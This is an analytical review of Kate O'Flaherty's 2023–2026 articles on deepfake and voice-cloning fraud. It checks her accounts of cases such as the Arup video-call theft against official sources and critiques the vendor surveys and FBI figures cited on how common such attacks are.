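# Kate O'Flaherty's coverage of deepfake scams and voice-cloning fraud

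## O'Flaherty's articles on deepfake fraud since 2023

Kate O'Flaherty is a freelance journalist who has spent more than ten years covering cybersecurity and privacy for publications including Wired, Forbes, the Guardian and the Times. O'Flaherty's author page on IT Pro, a technology news site for business readers, lists critical infrastructure, cyber warfare, application security and regulation as specialist areas. Since 2023, O'Flaherty has written at least five articles wholly or partly about criminals who use AI to imitate someone their victim trusts. Three appeared on IT Pro and two in SC Media UK, a trade publication for security staff.

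O'Flaherty's other recent pieces for IT Pro cover many subjects besides deepfakes, including North Koreans who take remote jobs under false identities, the poisoning of AI systems' memory and, in *AI risk decoded*, which AI risks businesses should worry about amid predictions of human extinction. The deepfake articles mostly open with some frauds and survey figures, then quote specialists, then give advice. The four articles up to early 2026 each quote four to six people, most of whom work for companies that sell security products or advice. As a result, fairly few sentences give O'Flaherty's own judgement.

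### How criminals clone a voice and fake a face

A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, uses a wider definition in *Deepfake Defences* that includes content that misrepresents "someone or something", while McAfee's *A guide to deepfake scams and AI voice spoofing* uses the word only for video and treats fake voices separately. A count of "deepfake attacks" may therefore include or exclude fake-voice phone calls.

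Most of the frauds in O'Flaherty's articles are social engineering, in which criminals get money or access by deceiving people and don't need to break any software. In CEO fraud, the criminal poses as a senior executive and tells an employee to send money or information. In business email compromise (BEC), a related fraud, the criminal hijacks or imitates a work email account to ask for payments or data. Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to generate new speech in that person's voice. Criminals can use it in these frauds to speak to an employee in a voice the employee knows, which an email can't provide.

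Voice cloning starts with a sample of the speaker's voice, which can come from videos, online meetings or earlier phone calls, according to the security firm Group-IB, whose outline appears in aggregoctt's *Here's how deepfake vishing attacks work*. ("Vishing" is voice phishing, the use of calls to trick people into giving up money or information.) The criminal feeds the sample to a speech synthesis model that has already learnt, from many hours of other people's recordings, how written words turn into sound. A short clip can be enough because the model needs it only for what sets this speaker apart, such as pitch, rhythm and accent. The criminal then types a sentence, and the model generates it in the speaker's voice.

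Microsoft's VALL-E, which O'Flaherty used as an example in 2023, handles sound much as a language model handles text. A codec, a program that compresses audio, turns a sample of someone's voice into a string of codes. The model uses those codes and a new text to predict the codes that would follow if the same person read the text aloud. The codec then turns the predicted codes back into sound.

Software that reads typed text aloud in a cloned voice produces a recording, which is good enough for a voicemail or a WhatsApp voice note but cannot answer a question. To hold a live conversation, a criminal can use voice-conversion software, which changes their own speech into the target's voice as they talk. Alternatively, a chatbot can write replies for the cloned voice to speak, a combination that cybersecurity researchers describe in Progreso Weekly's *Marco Rubio impersonator contacted officials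 using AI voice deepfakes*. *How to guard against voice cloning and deepfake scams*, published in January 2025 by ICAEW, the English and Welsh accountants' institute, reports that a speaker named Buckley held a free conversation of this sort with an imitation of the actor Michael Gambon's Dumbledore. Buckley told the audience that this would have been impossible six months earlier.

A common method on video calls is the face swap. Software locates the criminal's eyes, mouth and jawline in each webcam frame. A model trained on photographs or footage of the target then draws the target's face in the same pose, with the same expression. The software blends this face into the frame and sends the result to the meeting program as if it came from the camera. On a live call, all of this must happen many times a second. Criminals can avoid that work by playing a video made in advance, but then the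 fake "colleague" cannot respond to anything unexpected.

### The articles, from 2023 to 2026

The earliest of the five is IT Pro's *Six generative AI cyber security threats and how to mitigate them*, which the news aggregator Cyber Tzar (2023) logged on 19 June 2023. In it, O'Flaherty surveys for businesses how attackers might use generative AI, sorting the threats by what the tools produce: text, video, audio, images, code, and mixtures of these. A few paragraphs cover deepfakes. The experts O'Flaherty consulted expected text to matter most in the near future because text models were the most mature. They worried most about phishing, in which fraudulent messages trick people into handing over money or passwords.

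O'Flaherty wrote that video fakes of executives were "further down the line", and that models such as Runway's Gen-1 might one day help criminals trick employees into large transfers. Adam Blake, chief executive of the security firm ThreatSpike Labs, imagined fake footage of a CEO ordering a payment. In early 2024, a finance worker in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with fake colleagues. O'Flaherty has cited the case in all four later articles.

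O'Flaherty's 2023 coverage of voice fraud was also behind events. O'Flaherty wrote that an attacker "could" use audio models to make a convincing call, but the later articles describe a voice fraud against a British energy company in 2019. Matt Aldridge of the software company OpenText was more accurate in the same 2023 article, telling O'Flaherty that audio fakes were already "a reality". O'Flaherty may also have overstated the quality of cloned voices, writing without reservation that VALL-E could replicate tone and intonation and convey emotion, which is a more confident account than a fraud investigator would give in 2026.

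SC Media UK's *Tackling the Deep Fake Problem* no longer treats deepfake fraud as hypothetical. The article is undated, but O'Flaherty places the Hong Kong call "in February this year", so it dates from 2024. It is aimed at chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives responsible for a company's security. Its most useful idea comes from Andrew Rose of the training company SoSafe, who argued that deepfakes work because they strengthen an old technique, imitating someone with authority, and because people still trust live voice and video more than email. O'Flaherty similarly writes that few employees question a plausible request from a superior. She also writes that generative AI "such as ChatGPT" is making deepfakes more convincing. ChatGPT is a poor example, because a chatbot can supply the script for a call but the voice and face come from other kinds of model.

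The quality of deepfakes in 2024 is harder to judge than O'Flaherty's article suggests. Akhil Mittal of Synopsys, a software company, told O'Flaherty that what had been amateurish "now looks almost real". But Kev Breen of Immersive Labs, a security training firm, was less impressed in *Deepfakes Add a New Dimension to Social Engineering Scams*, an article by John Leyden, also for SC Media UK. Breen said that fakes made from a single photo or 30 seconds of speech were still fairly easy to spot, and that attackers did not use good video every day because making it took more than a point-and-click service. Other specialists in Leyden's article disagreed. Breen may well have been right about the average fake but wrong about how much that mattered, because one good fake is enough for a large theft and victims overlook many flaws. Thea Mannix, a neuroscientist at Praxis Security Labs, told Leyden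 that people tend to blame odd sound or picture on a poor connection.

O'Flaherty returned to the subject in SC Media UK's *Deepfake Attacks Are Happening. Here's How Firms Should Respond*. The article is also undated, but it can safely be dated to 2025 because it places the 2019 fraud six years earlier and cites a 2025 report by Gartner, a research and advisory company. It focuses on the price of deepfakes and the skill needed to make them. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at Gartner, told O'Flaherty that easy tools and cloud platforms had removed the technical barriers, so people with no expertise could make convincing audio and video. Gartner's report describes criminals who sell deepfakes as a service. Will Richmond-Coggan, a lawyer at Freeths, said that firms could rely less than before on glitches to spot a live fake. This was a common view by then. In May, the Irish Times (2025) had quoted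 a specialist who said that criminals were moving from spoofed executive emails to AI voice messages and fake meetings, using corporate presentations and media interviews as source material.

IT Pro's *Deepfake business risks are growing* has the best evidence of the five articles from people who investigate such attacks. It was probably published in early 2026, since it cites a September 2025 survey and appears just above articles about the threats expected in 2026 on O'Flaherty's IT Pro author page, which lists the newest articles first. O'Flaherty wrote it for business leaders and covered more than false payment orders. Alexia Konstantinidi, who works on incident response at the investigations firm Kroll, described a case in which attackers used an executive's cloned voice in a WhatsApp note to get an employee to download malware that stole passwords. The attackers then took data and deployed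 ransomware. Other interviewees talked about job applicants with fake faces, and about criminals turning to small and medium-sized companies as large ones improve their defences.

Konstantinidi is also the only person in the five articles to give a specific technical limit, saying that most voice-cloning models still struggled to reproduce regional accents and tone precisely, though they had improved a great deal in a year and supported more languages. This seems to conflict with O'Flaherty's 2025 account of the energy company fraud, in which the clone's German accent was supposedly good enough in 2019 to deceive a man who knew the real speaker. Both can be true if a German accent in English is easier to imitate than a particular town's way of speaking, or if the victim was not listening very critically. Konstantinidi's statement is based on several incidents and is the better guide to what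 the tools can do.

O'Flaherty's latest article, *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here's what to do* (IT Pro, 27 November 2026), states that voice "is becoming much easier to fake", and that audio is cheap and quick to produce and more convincing than video. The claim about cost and speed has support elsewhere. Jessica Barker, co-founder of the security consultancy Cygenta, told Page (2026), in *Deepfakes attacks on the rise*, that attackers use cloned voices more often than fake video, which they tend to save for specific, valuable targets. So O'Flaherty's 2023 ordering of audio ahead of video has held for everyday use, although video arrived much sooner than "further down the line" implied.

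In 2023, Blake also suggested that an attacker might combine a generated email, a fake video and a fake audio clip against a single victim. The combinations that O'Flaherty reported in 2026 were simpler and did not need video. Konstantinidi described a cloned voice message sent shortly before or after a tailored email, often to a helpdesk worker or security engineer. In the fraud against the Italian bank Fideuram, the fraudsters sent a WhatsApp message in the name of the group's chief executive, then called using an imitation of a lawyer's voice.

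### How much recorded speech a clone needs

Konstantinidi told O'Flaherty that five minutes or less of audio from a podcast, video interview or phone call can be enough for "a very convincing clone". That is surprisingly long compared with other published figures. McAfee, which sells scam protection, gave a figure of three seconds in Axios' *Generative AI is making voice scams easier to believe* (2023), a few days before O'Flaherty's first article. Breen said 30 seconds in 2024, and ICAEW reported a minute in January 2025. RTÉ's *All you need to know about voice spoofing and audio deepfakes*, from March 2026, gives "just a few seconds". In November 2026, Barker said that 12 seconds, or even five, can produce a very convincing copy.

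These numbers do not fall over time, and they shouldn't be read as a trend because they measure different things. McAfee's three seconds was a minimum. Help Net Security's *Your voice could be your biggest vulnerability* reports that it produced an 85% match with the real voice, which rose to 95% after the researchers trained a model on a small number of audio files. A match score measures how similar two voices are, not how many listeners the copy would fool. Group-IB also qualifies its figure, saying three seconds is "sometimes" adequate. Konstantinidi gave an upper bound for a high-quality imitation, which is consistent with every lower figure. A clone can also be far less convincing and still work for a ten-second voicemail over a bad line than for a long conversation with someone who has worked beside the real speaker for years.

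The better evidence of change since 2023 is what a criminal can do with the sample. Barker claims that five to 12 seconds of audio can produce a quality that McAfee's testers approached only with extra training, though Barker's claim is a practitioner's estimate and McAfee's result came from a test. Clones can now hold a conversation. The cost has also dropped so far that almost anyone can afford it. According to Trend Micro's *AI Voice Cloning* (2026), one person can set up a polished scam operation that includes voice cloning in a matter of hours, often for as little as $60 a month. Trend Micro sells security software and benefits from alarm about scams, but the figure is consistent with what Kaushik told O'Flaherty about cost the year before.

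The dispute over seconds and minutes hardly matters for a chief executive, because one podcast appearance supplies more speech than even Konstantinidi's figure requires. It does matter for everyone else in the company. An accounts clerk who has never spoken in public is fairly safe from imitation if a good clone takes five minutes of clean speech, but not if five seconds from a voicemail greeting is enough.

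## The frauds described in the articles

O'Flaherty's later articles return to a few real frauds, most of which get only a sentence or two. For four of the five below, an insurer, a government or the victim has given a fuller account. Those accounts correct O'Flaherty on several points and show that the evidence that AI was used is much stronger for some of the frauds than for others.

### The British energy company, 2019

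In her 2025 article for SC Media UK, O'Flaherty wrote that the chief executive of a UK energy firm sent $255,000 to criminals who had cloned the voice of the parent company's head. She said the clone was so convincing that it "bypassed the company's usual verification steps".

Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, gave the first public account in The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019). He put the loss at €220,000, which the newspaper converted to $243,000. O'Flaherty's figure is probably a later conversion of the same sum, because it implies about $1.16 to the euro, which is close to the exchange rate in the second half of 2025 and well above the 2019 rate.

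The Washington Post then got more detail from the insurer, including an email by the victim. Its report also ran in the Daily Herald as *An AI first*. On a Friday afternoon in March 2019, the victim answered a call from someone who sounded like his German boss, "Johannes". The caller addressed him by name and told him to pay a Hungarian supplier within the hour, supposedly to avoid late-payment fines. The bank details came by email. After the victim paid, the caller rang again to say that the parent company had reimbursed the money, and rang a third time that day to ask for a second payment. By then the victim had noticed that the reimbursement hadn't arrived and that the third call came from an Austrian number. He refused to pay and rang his real boss. While they were talking, the fake Johannes called again and demanded to speak to him. The caller therefore rang at least four times, one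 more than Kirsch counted.

Later retellings changed the story. In Dark Reading's *Deepfake Audio Nabs $35M in Corporate Heist* (2021), the criminals ask for another €100,000 two days after the first call. The first call was on a Friday, so that would have been a Sunday. The Journal also got its timeline directly from the insurer, so this request more likely came on the same day as the first call.

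Neither early report mentions a verification check that the voice got past. The victim wrote that he found the request "rather strange" but felt he had to comply because the voice was so lifelike. It seems that nobody used a check until after the first payment, although O'Flaherty's wording suggests that the technology defeated a working one.

The evidence that the criminals used AI is weak. Nobody recorded the call, the insurer did not know what software the criminals had used, and the police investigation ended without a suspect. Kirsch tried a commercial product on his own voice and thought the result sounded real, but this proves only that cloning was possible in 2019. A good human mimic could have made the same calls, and would have been able to hold several live conversations more easily than someone using the software of the time. The insurer's theory is still plausible, because researchers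 at the security firm Symantec told the Post that they knew of at least three frauds in which criminals had mimicked executives' voices. However, O'Flaherty presents the use of AI as a fact.

### The $35 million transfer, 2020

In the same article, O'Flaherty next describes a fraud in which criminals imitated a company's chief executive and persuaded "a bank manager" to transfer $35 million to "fake accounts", though the victim was not a bank manager.

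The most official account of the fraud is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Application of the United States for an Order for a Commissioner's Appointment* (2021). In it, a department lawyer asked a court in Washington for authority to collect bank records for prosecutors in Dubai. The lawyer described the person deceived as "the Victim Company's branch manager". Forbes, which uncovered the filing, updated its report in May 2023 after the foreign ministry of the United Arab Emirates said the company was an unnamed Japanese business. The manager worked at its Hong Kong branch.

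O'Flaherty mistakenly placed the branch manager at a bank, an easy mistake because "branch manager" makes most people think of one. In January 2025, well after the correction, ICAEW also placed the manager at a bank, in the Emirates. Dark Reading got the type of employer right but the country wrong.

According to the Emirati authorities, the manager received a call on 15 January 2020 that seemed to come from headquarters. The caller sounded like the company's director and said the company was about to buy another business and a lawyer would coordinate the purchase. Emails in the director's name followed. The "lawyer" then sent several emails, including a letter of authorisation from the director, and asked for $35 million. The manager sent it to several accounts.

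At least 17 people helped move the money through accounts in other countries. American officials became involved because two transfers totaling about $416,000, little more than 1% of the loss, had reached accounts at Centennial Bank in the United States. The accounts were real, so O'Flaherty's phrase "fake accounts" is also wrong. Neither the Justice Department nor Forbes explained how the company discovered the fraud.

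The Emirati investigators concluded that the criminals had used "deep voice" technology to simulate the director's voice. This is better evidence than the insurer's inference about the 2019 fraud, because it comes from a criminal investigation. But the American lawyer only repeated the conclusion, without giving a technical basis. The application was about bank records and did not depend on how the voice was made.

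Criminals still seem to combine a fake executive with a fake lawyer. In November 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against three men, one facing extradition from London, over an alleged $129 million fraud. Law360's *US Charges 3 Over $129M AI Scam Using Fake UK Lawyers* reports that the scheme used AI to impersonate executives and British lawyers. The impersonations included video as well as voice, according to IBTimes UK's *Fake CEOs and Lawyers Tricked Companies Worldwide Into Sending $129M* (2026).

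### Arup's Hong Kong office, 2024

O'Flaherty wrote in SC Media UK that criminals faked the face of Arup's chief financial officer in the video call that cost the engineering firm about $25 million, but in IT Pro she wrote that it was the chief technology officer's. The first version is correct. The Hong Kong government identified the fake as the finance chief of the UK head office in a written reply to a legislator in June 2024 (*LCQ9*), and the police had told reporters the same that February. The mix-up may have arisen because Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, has often spoken for the company about the fraud.

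It began in mid-January 2024, when an employee in the finance department received a message in the finance chief's name about a secret transaction, as Kong reported in *Everyone looked real*. The employee was suspicious at first but joined a video meeting with the "finance chief" and several apparent colleagues. Everyone else on the call was fake. The Standard's *$200m lost following CFO's order in meeting* reports four to six other participants. The employee briefly introduced themselves and had no other chance to speak. The "finance chief" gave instructions and ended the meeting abruptly. The fraudsters then sent further orders by instant message.

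Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts. The fraudsters also approached other staff in Hong Kong by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls. The employee discovered the fraud only after contacting the UK head office. Police received a report on 29 January, according to HKFP's *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024).

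Accounts differ on how long this took. Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm*, wrote that the company began its inquiries a week after the first contact. The Standard reported a week of transfers and then another week before the employee contacted head office. The Standard's account fits better with a first message in mid-January and a police report on the 29th.

Of the three payment frauds, the Arup case has the strongest evidence of AI use. A spokesperson told Prakash the criminals had used fake voices and images, and the police believed they had made these from public footage of the executives. But the fakes were less advanced than O'Flaherty's short accounts suggest. The fraudsters had recorded the meeting in advance, and the police found they had not interacted with the employee. Sergei Serdyuk of the software company NAKIVO told O'Flaherty the scam was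 very elaborate, which is true of the staging but not of the fakes.

The pre-recording also explains why the meeting was so one-sided. The fraudsters claimed to be busy senior executives, which made the employee reluctant to interrupt. They then moved to text messages, where they could reply to questions without a fake face. Greig later tried to make a live fake of himself with open-source software. He said in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025) that it took about 45 minutes and "wasn't particularly convincing".

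O'Flaherty's IT Pro article blames "hackers", but nobody broke into Arup's systems. Greig called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering", which is more accurate.

In May 2024, the same approach worked on another company, a multinational trading firm in Hong Kong. An employee received a WhatsApp message from a supposed UK finance chief and joined a video meeting that lasted nearly 30 minutes. The employee was told to send almost HK$4 million to a local account. The police again believed that the criminals had played altered public videos.

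### Kroll's case of the WhatsApp voice note

The case of the executive's cloned voice note, which Alexia Konstantinidi of Kroll described to O'Flaherty, is the only one of the five in which the fake led to a break-in. The employee downloaded an infostealer, malware that collects login details from a computer. Criminals who have these details can often sign in as the employee without defeating the company's security software. The ransomware that followed locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

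Konstantinidi gave O'Flaherty no company name, date or sum, and did not say how the victim discovered the attack or how Kroll established that the voice was a clone. The case therefore depends on the account of one investigator, whose employer sells help with such incidents. The claim is still credible, because Kroll's staff investigate attacks first-hand and a voice note leaves an audio file they could examine, unlike the unrecorded calls of 2019.

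Konstantinidi's case also shows that cloned voices can be used for more than requesting payments. A company that checks only payment requests would miss a fake message from an executive about a file. Ransomware can easily do more damage than a single false payment.

### KnowBe4 and the fake IT workers

The same IT Pro article also covers people who use deepfakes to get jobs, and O'Flaherty names KnowBe4, a US security training company, as a victim of "this type of attack". In 2024, the company hired a North Korean operative as a remote software engineer after successful video interviews. Luke Cooper, an analyst at SYTECH, told O'Flaherty that the operative had used a stolen identity and "AI-generated imagery". KnowBe4's staff almost certainly did not interview a deepfake, though many readers will conclude that they did.

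In *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us*, KnowBe4's founder, Stu Sjouwerman (2024), described the incident a week after it happened. The company had interviewed the candidate in four video calls, and the person on screen matched the photograph on the application. The background check found no problems because the name belonged to a real US citizen. The photograph was a stock picture altered with AI, and Sjouwerman published the original beside the fake.

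In a later post, *North Korean IT Worker Threat*, Sjouwerman (2024) wrote that KnowBe4 had "no reason to believe AI was used in the resume or interview process". A real person had appeared on camera, spoken very good English and known the CV well. The identity document was genuine apart from its picture. Interviewers who missed a forged photograph might also have missed a good face swap, so KnowBe4's denial does not prove that no deepfake was used. But the company had little reason to hide a live deepfake, which would have been less embarrassing than being fooled by an impostor in an ordinary interview.

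Cooper also said the deception came to light only when the operative "began installing malware on company devices", though only one device was involved. KnowBe4's security software raised an alert at 9:55 pm on 15 July 2024, and the new employee told the security team he had been following a guide to fix a slow router. He said he was unavailable for a call and then stopped replying. The team cut off the laptop about 25 minutes after the alert. KnowBe4's *North Korean Fake IT Worker FAQ* (2024) adds that the malware was an infostealer and that the company's tools blocked it before it ran.

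O'Flaherty had covered the incident more accurately the year before, in ITPro's *North Korean IT workers* (2025). The article does not claim that a deepfake was used at KnowBe4, and it notes that the attacker reached no valuable systems and took no data. It explains that the operative in these schemes usually asks the employer to send the laptop to a "laptop farm", an address where an accomplice keeps many machines running. The operative then connects from abroad, often working at night to match US office hours, and sends the salary to North Korea.

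David Sancho of Trend Micro told O'Flaherty that these workers usually keep a low profile and do just enough to stay employed. When they expect to lose the job, they often try to profit from their access by stealing data or deploying ransomware. KnowBe4's new employee instead tried to load malware as soon as the laptop arrived. The company guessed that he might have hoped to find information left by a previous user.

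Fake workers got much further at other companies. The security firm ReliaQuest told O'Flaherty that it had investigated more than 25 North Korean insiders working for its customers, including up to ten at one company within six months. Another firm, Sygnia, examined a laptop recovered in an FBI raid and found that the operative had turned Zoom, which the employer's security software trusted, into a remote-control tool.

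Live deepfakes did become part of these schemes. In October 2024, Sjouwerman wrote that there had been no sign of them in interviews so far. Six months later, Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK's IT contracting scams* (2025) reported recordings of suspected North Korean applicants using real-time deepfake video. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says this lets one operative interview for the same job several times with different faces and keeps the operative's own face off wanted notices. Sancho was therefore right to tell O'Flaherty in 2025 that applicants mask their faces in live interviews. In her later article, O'Flaherty makes a sound point about job applicants but uses the wrong company as her example.

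### Targets, channels and missing checks

In all three payment frauds, the criminals imitated someone at a head office and deceived a person at a subsidiary or branch who could move money. At the energy company and Arup, the head office was in another country. Distance helps the criminal because the victim is used to taking orders by phone or video and can't check them in person. Kroll's attackers and KnowBe4's applicant wanted access to computers, so a recruiter or an employee with no authority over payments was just as useful to them.

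The criminals rarely relied on a fake voice or face alone. They emailed bank details to the energy company, sent the branch manager a letter of authorisation and gave Arup's employee further orders by text. Each new message seemed to the victim to confirm the last, although the same people had sent them all. O'Flaherty's summaries mostly leave out this supporting material, which makes the deepfakes seem more important to the frauds than they were.

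Urgency was less common than deepfake warnings tend to suggest. The fake Johannes set a one-hour deadline, but the fraudsters who targeted Arup relied on secrecy and kept the deception going for at least a week. The American filing on the $35 million transfer mentions neither a deadline nor a demand for secrecy. KnowBe4's applicant had no need to rush anyone and went through a normal recruitment process with four interviews.

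At the energy company and at Arup, the victim exposed the fraud by contacting the real head office, but only after paying. The manager in the 2020 case had many documents, but they all came from the criminals, and there is no record of an independent check before the transfer. KnowBe4 did run checks, but these mostly confirmed that the stolen identity belonged to a real person. The company contacted the applicant's references only by email, and its courier would hand the laptop to anyone at the address who signed for it.

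## The surveys and experts behind the claims of growth

O'Flaherty's two main features on deepfake fraud, one for SC Media UK in 2025 and one for IT Pro in early 2026, use survey figures to show that such attacks are common. Three of the four figures come from Gartner and the fourth from Ironscales, which sells email security. The two companies counted different things, and none of the figures is a count of successful frauds.

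### Gartner's 62%

O'Flaherty wrote in IT Pro that 62% of organisations had experienced a deepfake attack. In SC Media UK she wrote that 43% had reported a fake audio call and 37% a fake video call. All three figures come from a single survey, in which Gartner (2025) questioned 302 cybersecurity leaders in North America, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia/Pacific. O'Flaherty calls it "a survey from September 2025", but Gartner conducted the interviews between March and May and published the results in September.

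Gartner's press release omits the survey question. It says the 62% had experienced an attack "involving social engineering or exploiting automated processes". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Deepfake Attacks Hit Two-Thirds of Businesses*, the second part refers to fakes that target face or voice recognition systems, so these attacks need not involve an employee. In ITPro's *Generative AI attacks are accelerating at an alarming rate*, 44% reported fake audio calls to staff, 36% fake video calls, 32% attacks on voice recognition and 30% attacks on face recognition. O'Flaherty's figures for calls differ by only one point and match Gartner's *Why CIOs Can't Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025).

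The four percentages add up to 142, so many firms must have reported more than one kind of attack. At least 44% of firms had some kind of fake call, and at most 62% did. Up to 18% may therefore have encountered deepfakes only as attempts to fool a login or identity check. O'Flaherty's articles are mostly about a different kind of attack, in which criminals deceive employees.

Most of these attacks probably did little damage. At its London conference, Gartner (2025) described the 62% as organisations with "at least one minor incident". Çelebi (2025), in *Sophos*, reported that 6% of the audio cases led to business interruption, financial loss or loss of intellectual property. The headline credits the security firm Sophos, but the figures match Gartner's. The 6% could mean 6% of all the firms, or about 18, or 6% of those that received fake calls, or about eight. O'Flaherty's readers could have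 judged their risk better from either number than from the 62%.

### Ironscales' 85%

IT Pro also reports that 85% of IT leaders at "mid-range and large enterprises" had experienced at least one deepfake attack in the past year. The figure comes from Ironscales's *Beyond Detection* (2025). The polling company Censuswide surveyed 500 IT and cybersecurity professionals, from managers to top executives, between 8 and 16 September 2025. All worked in the United States at companies with 1,000 to 10,000 employees. O'Flaherty doesn't mention that the survey was limited to the United States.

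Respondents were asked how often their organisation had "encountered deepfake‑related incidents" in the last year. According to a footnote, these range from "basic image alterations and doctored emails" to live voice and video fakes. A phishing email from an account with a fake profile picture would count. Static images and personalised phishing emails were the most common types, at 59% each, while 41% of respondents reported live fake video.

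O'Flaherty's wording closely follows an earlier ITPro story, *Organizations warned of "significant lag" in deepfake protection investment*, which also changed "incidents" to "attack". Ironscales made this change easy by using the two words interchangeably. O'Flaherty introduces Ironscales' 85% as an estimate of "an even bigger impact" than Gartner's, but it is a looser count. The surveys nearly agree on live video, with 41% for Ironscales and 36% or 37% for Gartner.

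An invented example shows how much the definition matters. Suppose that in one year, out of 100 companies:

- 20 receive a live call with a fake voice or face, and two of them lose money
- 15 others have no such call, but someone tries to fool their face or voice recognition
- 30 others see only phishing emails with altered pictures
- 35 see nothing

A survey that asked only about fake calls would give 20%. Adding attacks on recognition systems, as Gartner did, would give 35%, and adding doctored images and emails, as Ironscales did, would give 65%. The share of companies that lost money to a fake call is 2% in all three cases.

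IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) gives a lower figure, from a study of data breaches. Just over a quarter of organisations worldwide reported AI-generated attacks, and deepfake impersonation was the most common type, at 45%. If that means 45% of the affected organisations, about one in nine organisations overall had faced a deepfake.

Ironscales also reports that 55% of respondents' organisations lost money to deepfake or AI voice fraud, with average losses above $280,000 over the year, though in one place it wrongly calls this the average "per incident". The 55% is hard to believe next to Gartner's 6%, even allowing for the wider definition. In the same survey, 99% of respondents said they were confident in their defences. Ironscales attributes this contradiction to wishful thinking, but careless answers could also explain it, and would make the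 loss figures unreliable too.

Ironscales has an obvious interest in the result. The company advises businesses in its report to keep email as their top priority, and ends by inviting them to ask it for help with "deepfake defenses". This doesn't make the data false, but does give Ironscales a reason to choose a broad definition. Gartner sells research and advice, so it also benefits from concern about new threats, but here it advised clients against "sweeping changes".

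### What security managers can know

Neither survey could establish whether the voices and faces were synthetic. A manager usually knows only what an employee reported, and an ordinary mimic on a bad line may sound like a clone. Managers also can't report fakes that nobody noticed. Sloan (2025) points out in *Deepfake Scam or Inside Job?* that a company often has no recording of the call, so an employee who stole money could blame a deepfake that never existed. Sloan works for the security company Zscaler and gives no example, but the possibility is a good reason to treat unrecorded cases with care.

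Surveys of this kind also tend to leave out ordinary businesses. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025 technical report* warns about studies that focus on larger organisations with specialist IT staff, because most businesses are small and have none. The government's own survey aims to represent UK businesses of every size. In the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 43% of businesses reported a cyber breach or attack of any kind in the past year. The figure for large businesses was 69%, well below the share of American firms that told Ironscales about deepfakes alone. The two countries may differ, but it seems more likely that the surveys set very different thresholds for what to report.

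The evidence that attacks are increasing is weaker than the evidence that they happen. Gartner's figures cover a single year. Ironscales has run its survey twice, and the share of respondents reporting recorded voice fakes rose from 25% in 2024 to 52% in 2025. Some of that rise is probably real, given how cheap the tools have become, but people also report more deepfakes once they have heard of them, and the share whose organisations had provided deepfake training rose from 68% to 88% over the same period.

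### The FBI's first count of AI-related fraud

The FBI published its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* in April 2026, after both features had come out. The report summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. It is the first edition to count AI-assisted crime separately, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

| Complaints to the FBI in 2025 | Number | Reported losses |
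|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion |
| All crime, AI-related | 22,364 | $893 million |
| Business email compromise (BEC) | 24,768 | $3.05 billion |
| BEC, AI-related | 135 | $30.3 million |

Business email compromise (BEC) is the closest category to the payment frauds that O'Flaherty describes. About one BEC complaint in 180 was AI-related, and these complaints accounted for 1% of BEC losses. The FBI applies the label to any complaint that mentions AI, including those about emails written with a chatbot. The number involving a cloned voice or fake face must therefore be lower, unless victims failed to recognise them. The report gives no total for deepfakes. The nearest figure is the just over $5 million that victims reported losing to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, often with a cloned voice.

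The true figures are almost certainly higher, because many victims don't report fraud and some never learn that AI was involved. The FBI argues that AI-related investment losses of $632 million, out of more than $8 billion, demonstrate that many victims don't realise AI's role, but that doesn't follow, since many of the other scams may not have used AI. The FBI's numbers still make Ironscales' look doubtful. If 55% of its 500 respondents' companies lost an average of $280,000, they lost about $77 million in total, more than twice what all complainants reported to the FBI as AI-related BEC. Underreporting could explain some of the gap, but 500 companies are a tiny part of the American economy.

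A much larger estimate also rests on the FBI's data. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America put the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. That is about seven times the FBI's figure of $893 million, the same ratio as for the two organizations' totals for all online crime. The federation appears to have applied a general correction for underreporting, without new evidence about AI.

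The FBI has no earlier AI count, but it has earlier figures for BEC. Sloan gives 21,442 complaints and $2.8 billion in losses for 2024. Complaints rose about 16% in 2025 and losses about 9%, while losses from all internet crime rose 26%. If deepfakes had greatly increased the success of payment fraud against American businesses, BEC losses should have grown faster.

### Who O'Flaherty quotes

The two features quote ten people. Half work for companies that sell security or data-protection products.

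| Type of employer | SC Media UK, 2025 | IT Pro, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security or software vendor | Michael Tigges (Huntress), Crystal Morin (Sysdig), Ruth Wandhöfer (Blackwired) | Sergei Serdyuk (NAKIVO), Mark McClain (SailPoint) |
| Consultancy or investigations firm | Camden Woollven (GRC International Group) | Alexia Konstantinidi (Kroll), Luke Cooper (SYTECH) |
| Analyst firm | Apeksha Kaushik (Gartner) | None |
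| Law firm | Will Richmond-Coggan (Freeths) | None |

Specialists like these can see incidents that never become public, because victims hire them or use their software. Konstantinidi's account of the cloned WhatsApp message is the best example, but none of the other nine describes an attack that their own firm observed. Serdyuk and Cooper retell well-known cases. Most of the others describe general trends or make predictions, such as Tigges's prediction that fake Zoom meetings will become more interactive. McClain says deepfakes have improved "a staggering amount" in six months but gives no measurement.

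Kaushik's role is a particular weakness of the SC Media UK article. Gartner put her forward as the analyst to explain its 43% and 37% figures, so O'Flaherty's main statistics and the first expert to interpret them come from the same company. Nobody in the article questions how Gartner counted an attack.

Neither feature quotes a victim, a police officer or an academic researcher. A victim could have explained why the request seemed normal, and Arup's Rob Greig had already spoken publicly about that case. Police could have said how many reports they receive and how often they confirm that a voice was fake. An independent researcher could have tested the vendors' claims about quality. O'Flaherty names her experts' employers, so readers can see their commercial interest, but she rarely compares one expert's claims with another's.

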